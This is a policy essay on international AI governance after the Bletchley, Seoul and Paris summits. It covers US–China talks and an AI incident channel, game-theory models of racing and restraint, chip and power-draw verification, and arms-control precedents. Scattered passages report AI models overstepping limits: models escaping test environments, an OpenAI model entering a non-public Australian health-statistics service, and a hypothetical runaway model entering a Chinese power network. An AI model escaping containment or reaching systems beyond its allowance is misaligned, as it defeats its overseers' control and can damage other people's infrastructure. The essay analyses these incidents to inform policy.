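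Because Llama is open-weight, the institutes could run it without negotiating for access. A joint test of an unreleased model is much harder to arrange, but in late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This was an improvement on April, when Politico reported that three developers had not given access.

Britain and the United States have since dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute a few days after the Paris summit, and the US Commerce Department renamed its own in June 2025. The network also dropped the word in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

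The new names reflect a change in politics more than a change in the work. The British institute still tests frontier models, including Mythos, for dangerous capabilities. But a government that wants its institute to focus on hacking and weapons may spend less on other problems, such as bias or models that deceive their users.

### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 independent experts on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings together governments, companies and researchers. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the panel presented its first report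 there after three months' work.

The United States has opposed the panel. The General Assembly appointed the 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. EU countries and China voted in favour, but they want different things from the UN. Switzerland spoke in Geneva for about 40 countries, many of them EU members, and asked for human rights to be at the centre of AI governance.

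China emphasises development. Song Haitao, a member of the panel who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, said that developing countries lack the capacity to test AI systems and write standards. Song also said that China was helping them through the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. This fits the aims of China's new organisation, WAICO.

The co-chairs of the Dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September 2026 that identifies areas of broad agreement, with the protection of children among the clearest. The next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is supposed to work towards common understandings on the main priorities. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that universal membership gives the UN legitimacy but makes substantial agreement difficult.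 The New Delhi Declaration had the same difficulty with fewer than half as many members.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, drafted the first binding international treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must ensure that their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU signed, and so did the United States under Biden. The treaty does not bind the United States unless it ratifies, which looks unlikely under an administration that rejects global governance of AI. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed.

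Although the treaty is binding, it would do little to restrain the competition over frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and each country may decide how to apply its principles to private companies. A government could comply with the treaty and still let its developers release models as fast as they liked.

### What would have happened without the summits

The company frameworks are the best test of whether the summits changed anything. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies before Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, finds that the Seoul commitments drew on these documents. So the three leading developers were mostly promising in public to do what they already did.

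The summits may have influenced even these early frameworks. Before Bletchley, the British government had urged leading developers to publish their safety policies. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, three months after Britain announced the summit, and OpenAI published its own a month after the summit. Both companies also had their own reasons to publish, so the timing is weak evidence that the summit influenced them.

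The evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect is better for companies that followed later. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline. They would probably have needed something similar soon anyway, because the EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models began that August and California's law took effect the following January. The Seoul commitments seem to have brought their work forward by six months to a year. Naver in South Korea and G42 in the UAE faced less pressure from either law, so the summit is a more likely cause of their frameworks.

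The Seoul summit may have influenced the laws. A legislator in California could more easily require a document that the largest developers had already agreed to write, because lobbyists would have struggled to argue that writing it was impossible.

The summits deserve more credit for the network of national testing institutes, which grew directly out of the Seoul statement, than for the institutes themselves. Two days before Bletchley, Biden ordered NIST to develop tests for advanced AI models, and Britain already had a government task force on frontier AI. The two UN bodies came from separate negotiations in New York, which the governments in Paris only endorsed.

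The science report would probably not have existed in 2024 without Bletchley. The UN's panel might have done similar work, but it published its first report more than two years after Bengio's interim one. Models changed a great deal in that time, and governments would have written their first rules for them without a shared account of the evidence.

China's presence is the hardest result of the summit to judge. The Chinese government had published its own proposals for global AI governance two weeks before Bletchley, so it was already seeking a role in the discussion. But the summit gave Chinese and American officials a text on catastrophic risk that both had accepted, while the United States was tightening its controls on chips. They have since discussed the subject in bilateral talks.

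## US and Chinese talks on AI risk

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the delegations were poorly matched. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* instead describes the American delegation as generalist diplomats and White House staff without authority over frontier models. The talks produced no concrete understanding and lapsed after Trump returned to office.

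Joe Biden and Xi Jinping achieved more in Lima that November, when each declared that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither president made this restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought it wise, so they only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. The statement is easy to understand because it covers a single decision, but it leaves out the steps leading up to it. A president could still choose to launch missiles because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack.

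### From Beijing to Shenzhen

MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks resumed because of Anthropic's Mythos model. On 7 April 2026, the company announced that Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic shared the model with organisations that could use it to protect their systems, but none were Chinese, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. Chinese officials now had good reason to discuss what American models could do, and American officials could expect Chinese developers to build something similar.

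Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", which include criminals and terrorists. This aim is hard to reconcile with open-weight models, which anyone can download and which both governments encourage. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent said the talks were possible because "we are in the lead".

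The incident channel began as an American proposal at a trade meeting. On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at a bank's headquarters in Manhattan. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent suggested that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Li said only that the talks had been "not bad". Greer said that export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, the subject China had most consistently wanted to reopen, were not up for discussion.

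Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel in Washington later that week. In October the two sides were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one result of their next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

### The American and Chinese accounts

The table compares statements about the 2026 meetings from the White House and Bessent with those from China's foreign ministry and the state news agency Xinhua. A dash marks a point missing from one side's statements.

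| Meeting | Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Government dialogue on AI | Bessent promised a "protocol" | The leaders agreed to hold a dialogue |
| Beijing, May | Keeping models from non-state groups | Bessent gave this as the aim | — |
| Washington, September | Dialogue on risks and benefits | "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next round by November | "AI Dialogue", next round in November |
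| Washington, September | Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Washington, September | Using the term "super intelligence" | Agreed | — |
| Washington, September | Military crisis communications | Agreed to speed up work on them | Agreed to sign a memorandum on them |
| Shenzhen, November | Exchanging testing practices | Bessent expected this beforehand | — |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | — |
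| Shenzhen, November | Human control of AI in general | Bessent expected to exchange practices for this | Xi called for it |

The American and Chinese accounts differed most after the Beijing visit. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI. Four days after the visit ended, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed on a government dialogue on AI. Asia Society sees the lack of an American announcement as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready for the dialogue.

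The American and Chinese accounts of the Washington summit match much more closely. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and their sentences on the incident channel are nearly identical except for one term. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and says the presidents agreed on this name, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The Chinese text still uses "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the Super Intelligence Dialogue is not only about systems far more capable than people.

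The accounts differ again in November. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also mentioned the incident channel. In Xinhua's coverage of the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) reported that the two countries were setting up an AI dialogue but left out the testing practices and the channel.

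Reporters shorten speeches for ordinary reasons, so this omission is weak evidence of what the Chinese government thinks. But Xinhua's official account of the Shenzhen meeting has only one sentence on AI, and it doesn't mention testing either. The exchange of testing practices is probably still an American proposal that China has neither accepted nor rejected publicly.

It is also uncertain whether the round of talks promised for November took place. Two days before the presidents met, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a separate round.

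### How the incident channel would work

Suppose an American developer loses control of a model during a test, and the model gets into a Chinese power company's control network. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to servers in Virginia and suspect an attack. A quick message from Washington explaining the accident could stop the Chinese government from retaliating. For this to work, the developer has to notice the escape and tell the US government, an official has to decide it is serious enough to report, and somebody with authority in Beijing has to receive the message and believe it.

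The governments have not published a threshold for sending a message. The American proposal's phrase "national security events" is vague, as is "serious incidents", which Bessent used in November. Just before the September talks, American and Chinese security experts offered clearer examples. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), they worried about an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation. Either government might then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. Besides a hotline, the experts proposed putting nuclear systems off limits and requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

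Real incidents have been less dramatic. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether the United States would have to send China a message if an American model did the same to a Chinese health database. If the threshold were high enough to exclude such cases, the channel might go unused for years, and its staff would get no practice before a real crisis. If the threshold were lower, each government would regularly have to admit to embarrassing failures by its own companies.

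The United States and China have also not decided who would send alerts. EconoTimes reports that public statements do not say who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. The usual model for such a channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987 and which still operates around the clock, according to *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026).

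Even a well-staffed office can't warn the other government about an incident that no one has reported to it. An American developer's clearest duty is to report to California, often within 15 days, and China's four-hour rule may not apply to a runaway model. The US government could therefore learn of an escape from a Chinese official's complaint instead of from the developer. Faster reporting within each country would probably improve the channel as much as anything the two governments negotiate.

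Open-weight models raise another difficulty, because Bessent described the channel as covering incidents that involve a country's own models. If a criminal group in a third country used a copy of Qwen to attack an American port, the Chinese government might know nothing about it, but American officials could still blame China for not warning them. A government could also launch a deliberate cyberattack and claim that it had lost control of a model. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for sending a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one. A technical accident could therefore still look like an attack.

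### Testing practices and military decisions

Bessent said the two governments had agreed to set up the incident channel, but he was more cautious about testing, saying only that they "expect" to exchange practices. MacCarthy and Schonander propose starting with three dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. Experts would compare how they test for these dangers before a model's release and how they reduce them, without either side having to make concessions in return.

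Some of this is much easier to share than the rest. A realistic test of hacking ability contains methods that the other side could use, and the American tests are classified. Methods for isolating a model during a test reveal less about what the model can do. They would also have been useful in the summer, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments. According to EconoTimes, Brookings researcher Kyle Chan said that cooperation might begin with nonsensitive technical information, though distrust could still hinder it.

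The understanding on military AI may be more important, but its wording is unclear. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", AsiaOne reports. Later in the same interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

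These rules are very different. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule unless somebody approved each shot, but not the second. "Involved" is also vague. It covers both an officer who studies one target for an hour before deciding to attack it and an officer who approves a computer's list of 200 targets in five minutes. A commander could therefore follow the second rule and still let a machine make nearly all the choices in a battle.

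Xinhua reports more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account, but Xinhua describes it as Xi's wish, not an agreement. The Lima statement is firmer evidence of a shared position because both governments acknowledged it and it concerns one clearly defined decision, the use of nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, Trump and Xi have extended the principle of human control to conventional warfare, where armies have far more reason to want machines that act quickly.

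### Chip curbs and the rejection of global rules

The presidents made these promises while competing in public. On 16 November, three days before they met, the Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

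In the CNBC interview, Bessent said that competition would not affect the military understanding, and that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American developers to stay ahead. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, thinks the United States can tighten export controls and still cooperate with China on safety. This is plausible, because two governments can compete over chips while both wanting to avoid an accidental war. But the controls could still reduce goodwill in the talks. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts name them among the main tests of the relationship after Shenzhen.

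### Crisis management, cover or a first step

The talks so far look most like crisis management. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents left their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement, but argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saying that the emphasis on working-level and military contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable than the leaders' personal diplomacy. An incident channel fits this purpose well because it doesn't require either side to slow its AI development.

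A more cynical interpretation is that the talks provide cover for racing. Bessent, who leads the American side, warned two weeks before the Washington summit that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). This is good evidence that the administration means to keep racing, but he said it in public, so the talks do not conceal that intention. They would be more effective as cover if they persuaded Congress or the public that further rules were unnecessary, and there is little sign of that yet.

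Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators think Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining an advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai in July. The timing does not fit well, because the presidents had already agreed to a dialogue in May. Bessent's claim that the United States can talk because it is ahead is equally self-serving. Each side evidently wants to appear to be negotiating from strength, which could make it harder for either to admit to an accident.

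Some analysts hope the talks will lead to shared rules. McGuire wants agreements that would put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests that the governments could define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled hacking, biological weapons and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals ask too much for now. They prefer "parallel" action, in which each side learns from the other and adopts, for its own reasons, whatever it finds useful, as Biden and Xi did in Lima. Red lines might follow once the two sides trust each other more.

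Parallel action is the most realistic of these proposals while Trump opposes new guardrails, but it works only for precautions that are worth taking alone. A developer benefits from a secure test environment whatever its rivals do, but delaying a powerful model for six months may help a rival that does not wait. Talks that avoid all bargaining could therefore make testing safer without slowing the race.

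### Why the agencies may not follow through

A president can make a statement about human control without much help, but an incident channel needs staff, and exchanging testing practices requires experts who understand the tests and have permission to discuss them. Asia Society argues that neither government has yet combined technical knowledge with political authority, a problem it calls the "expertise-authority gap".

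In the United States, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre has the most expertise in evaluating frontier models, but its arrangements with developers are voluntary and it cannot block a release. In April the White House pushed out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

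Other agencies have what the centre lacks, but each has its own drawbacks. The National Security Agency has more influence and understands hacking, but an intelligence service is an awkward partner for talks with China. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological dangers. The State Department's arms control bureau deals with the risk of escalation. Bessent leads the talks because they grew out of the trade negotiations he was already leading. His role gives the talks direct access to Trump, but his small staff is new to AI and has to coordinate all the other agencies.

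China has a similar problem. The internet regulator, the industry ministry, the foreign ministry, the security services and the army all have some responsibility for AI, but none of them clearly has the power to assess the risks of frontier models. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, might attend the first meeting. Cai would bring plenty of authority, but without technical experts the meeting could turn out like the one in Geneva.

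Asia Society blames the end of the Geneva talks mainly on who staffed them. The change of president is a simpler explanation, since Trump dropped much of Biden's AI policy and might well have dropped the talks regardless of who staffed them. Still, a permanent office is harder to abandon than an occasional meeting. The old nuclear centre has stayed open since Ronald Reagan's presidency, through the collapse of the Soviet Union and every change of president.

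The choice of subject could also hold the talks back. Asia Society thinks nuclear, biological and chemical dangers may be the easiest subject to start with, because neither government wants anyone else to acquire such weapons. It considers cybersecurity especially sensitive, since the United States accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and copying American models. Yet most of the incidents that might be reported through the new channel would involve computer networks. Asia Society expects even a modest arrangement to take at least one to two years.

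### The EU and the Miami meeting

The EU is not part of these talks, although its companies and hospitals are as exposed to a runaway model as those in the United States or China. The incident channel will connect only Washington and Beijing, so it would not have helped Australia in June and would not warn Denmark about a model in a Danish hospital's network. European officials would have to rely on developers' reports under the EU's Code of Practice, and no Chinese developer was among the first to sign it.

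For now, though, the United States and China have little means of bypassing the EU, because they have agreed on no rules for developers. An American company that sells in Europe must obey the AI Act whatever Trump and Xi discuss. Their talks could even help the EU. If the two countries settled on a definition of a serious incident, the EU could use it too, and developers would have less paperwork. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the talks could eventually grow into a network of specialists from many countries. This would fill a gap in the existing network of testing institutes, which does not include China. MacCarthy and Schonander want any such forum to stay out of regulation, however, so it would support the EU's technical work more than it would spread EU laws.

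Trump and Xi plan to hold their next meeting, the fourth of the year, in mid-December at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting at his golf club near Miami. The EU is a G20 member, so European leaders will be at the summit, but the EU will not take part in the presidents' meeting.

Trade may take up most of the presidents' time, because they still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a tariff truce, which they extended by two months in September. The same officials run the trade and AI talks, so a quarrel over tariffs could easily delay both. Success on trade would not guarantee progress on AI, but the presidents could at least name the offices that will run the incident channel. Doing so would commit neither of them to slowing down.

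## When a non-binding agreement can restrain rivals

A state shows restraint when it forgoes something it would otherwise have done, such as training a more powerful model or letting a weapon choose its own targets. Signing a declaration, holding talks and sharing information can all lead to restraint, but a government can do all of them without giving anything up. The same is true of naming the offices that will run an incident channel, useful as that would be. The Lima statement is a borderline case, because it may not have restrained Biden or Xi, who already agreed with it, but could still restrain a successor who was tempted to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons.

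Restraint is hard to observe because it depends on what a state would have done without the agreement. If the United States releases no dangerous model next year, the reason could be an understanding with China, a warning from the NSA or a failed training run. The clearest evidence of restraint is a government giving up something it already had or had firmly planned.

### Two games

Whether a promise without penalties can restrain states depends on what each would gain by breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each gains by cheating. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to state A, and the second is its value to state B.

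| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A should therefore race whatever B does, and so should B, which leaves each with 1 when both could have had 3. A declaration doesn't change these payoffs, so A still does better by racing even if it fully believes B's promise to hold back.

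In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman call this game a trust dilemma. Only one payoff needs to change to produce it. Racing alone is now worth 2 instead of 5, perhaps because the winner might lose control of the AI it built.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

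A now prefers to restrain if B does and to race if B does, so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* is above 0.5. A declaration that raised A's confidence from 40% to 60% would therefore change its decision. But if restraining while B raced were worth −3 instead of 0, A would have to be at least 80% sure that B would restrain.

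In 1990 the economist Robert Aumann pointed out that, even in a stag hunt, a promise to cooperate is weak evidence that it will be kept. A state that secretly plans to race still wants its rival to hold back, because racing is worth 2 to it if the rival holds back and only 1 if the rival races too. It would therefore sign the same declaration as an honest state. A sacrifice, such as cancelling a programme or admitting inspectors, is more convincing.

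### Which game the powers are playing

*Against racing to AGI* starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which joint restraint is worth 3 and racing alone is worth 4. The paper lowers the value of a joint race from 2 to 1 because of the danger of war and loss of control. It also lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres before the lead became decisive. Racing and restraint are then equally good against a rival that restrains, but racing is still better against a rival that races. A cautious government would therefore race until the value of racing alone fell slightly below 3. The game would then be a stag hunt, in which each side does better to restrain if the other does.

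Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that whether a non-binding agreement can restrain rivals depends mainly on how bad governments think a loss of control would be. Their model assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If governments think the catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does, and they need no agreement. If they worry little about it, they race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, both may want to pause but need to trust each other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the follower sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium now but that it is growing as concern about AI rises. However, much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, while the model depends on what governments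 believe.

An agreement is pointless if both sides would rather race together than restrain together. Game theorists call this deadlock. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han had this structure within each round, because two unsafe players earned 2 points each and two safe players earned 1 each. Only the risk of a setback at the end made caution worthwhile. Over a whole game, two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe could expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding the setback. Racing together was therefore better if the risk was below about 13%. Politicians who regard loss of control as science fiction may also see the AI race as a deadlock, and they could sign a declaration purely for appearances.

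Some company heads' statements fit a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the others do. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, better fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side prefers to race whatever the other does. If Trump means it, a promise from China would not be enough to make him hold back.

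### How quickly cheating comes to light

Repetition can make restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that cheats now may face a racing rival later. Suppose two states play the game above repeatedly. Both show restraint until one discovers the other cheating, and then both race permanently. Let *v* be the value a state places on a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now, so a *v* of 0.9 means next period's benefit is worth 90% as much. Let *k* be the number of periods before the rival discovers the cheating.

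Restraint pays 3 in every period. Cheating pays 5 for *k* periods and 1 after that. The periods after discovery make up a share *v*ᵏ of the total value of all periods, so restraint is at least as good as cheating if

3 ≥ 5(1 − *v*ᵏ) + *v*ᵏ, or *v*ᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

For the agreement to hold, *v* must be at least 0.5 if the rival detects cheating after one period (immediate detection), and at least 0.79 if detection takes three periods. A state with a *v* of 0.7 would keep the agreement under immediate detection, because restraint is worth 10 in total and cheating is worth 7.3. If detection took three periods, cheating would be worth 12.1, so the state would cheat.

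The only penalty here for breaking an agreement is that the other side stops cooperating, which it can do without a court or a binding treaty. But both sides need terms clear enough to tell when someone has broken them.

Fast progress in AI makes the condition harder to meet. Each period is the time it takes to gain an advantage by cheating, so inspections every six months may be frequent enough for missiles but far too rare for AI models. A government may also expect the contest to end soon. If each period brings a 25% chance of a decisive win, after which later periods no longer matter, a *v* of 0.95 falls to about 0.71, which is too low to meet the condition with a three-period delay.

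The time available to respond would also shrink during a pause, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). In the paper's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because its progress slows as it has less left to copy. If the follower starts a year into the pause, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The time falls because both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret project launched later starts with more computing power.

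Gan then compares the cost of monitoring with what each country gains from the pause. A 32% chance of catching a secret project in time is enough to deter one, because a country that is caught ends up in an ordinary race. As the response time shrinks, the countries need more intensive monitoring to keep that chance at 32%, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes a pause impossible from the start. Gan chose the national payoffs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. Still, they make a five-year pause such as the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which runs from 2035 to 2040, look difficult unless monitoring becomes cheap.

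The problem is worse when the rivals have equal computing power. A follower six months behind the leader then catches up in 4.4 months. American chip controls could therefore give the United States more time to answer Chinese cheating, but they also leave China less able to answer American cheating, which gives China a reason to refuse the deal.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's two-company model, unless the risk of disaster is so high that restraint can survive any delay in detection. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies so that rivals learn of progress sooner. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, they find that faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because each company may wait for proof that the other has stopped before it stops too. A common start date might help.

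### What inspectors could check

Fudenberg and Koh report that in 2026 more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI. Most proposed tools track chips, since training a frontier model takes many thousands of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task of accounting for AI chips into monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Finding hidden chips is the hardest part. Satellite pictures reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts (enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips), mainly because of their large cooling equipment. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit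 in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a determined government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. As algorithms improve, smaller sites will become dangerous, which will make hidden threats even harder to find.

Inspectors have a better chance of detecting secret training in a data centre they already know about. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a power meter outside the operator's control could reveal a secret training run. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Answering users' questions produces no such rhythm. In simulations, the method detected at least 87% of the best-disguised runs within a day. In small-scale training, disguising a run also took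 93 to 267% more computing to get the same result. Nobody has yet tried the method on measurements from a real facility of this kind, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off false alarms.

A power meter is much worse at measuring how much computing a site has done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) concludes that power readings alone constrain hidden computation only weakly. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if governments do not trust the monitoring, they may have to switch their chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. Restraint would then be far more expensive, because they would lose the income from serving customers.

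Counting chips also misses research on better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on such research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but some are not ready for use.

Even good verification tools help only if governments allow their use, and Rendall and colleagues regard whether they will as a key uncertainty. Gan cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. A power meter would reduce this risk, since a rival would learn much less from it than from an inspector who reads the code.

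### Agreements that held and agreements that failed

Older agreements between rivals suggest that legal force matters less than one might expect:

| Agreement | Binding? | Main checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | None | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| SALT II nuclear limits, 1979 | Never ratified | Satellites | Both sides largely complied until 1986 |
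| INF missile treaty, 1987 | Yes | Inspectors and satellites | Both sides destroyed their missiles; the United States left in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | National reports and air measurements | Countries phased out nearly all the listed chemicals |
| Basel I bank rules, 1988 | No | Bank supervisors and investors | Over 100 countries adopted them |

The United States gave up little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention, because President Richard Nixon had already ended its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. In the detection example, a state that values next year 95% as much as this year would cheat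 if discovery took 14 years or more. The Soviet Union also had little reason to fear that the United States would restart a programme it thought it didn't need.

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose secrets. This is a discouraging precedent for AI because a laboratory can make vaccines and weapons with much of the same equipment, and a data centre can likewise both serve customers and train a forbidden model.

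Nuclear arms control did better because satellites could count missile silos long before a rival could build enough new ones to matter. SALT II was not binding because the US Senate never approved it, yet in 1985 President Ronald Reagan had the missile tubes of an older submarine disabled so that a new one would not take the country over the treaty's limit. Reagan abandoned the limits the next year, accusing the Soviet Union of violations.

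The weapons talks also show that a race can move to whatever an agreement leaves out. The first SALT agreements, in 1972, limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. A limit on computing power could similarly push AI developers to work harder on algorithms.

The Montreal Protocol made joining more worthwhile by restricting trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out. A fund also helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. American officials had calculated that cutting these chemicals would benefit the United States even if no other country cut them. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile for countries to join and comply.

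Even so, detection was slow. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. The protocol survived the delay largely because the profits from cheating went to a few foam manufacturers and China as a country gained almost nothing.

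The Basel accords are the most encouraging case for supporters of non-binding agreements. In 1988, central bankers and supervisors agreed that an international bank should hold capital of at least 8% of its risk-adjusted assets. A bank with €100 million in ordinary business loans would need €8 million of capital to absorb losses. Each country could have helped its own banks by requiring less capital. But American and British regulators had already agreed on a common standard, and a foreign bank that fell short risked trouble in New York and London. Governments then wrote the rules into national law, so each bank's own supervisor could enforce them.

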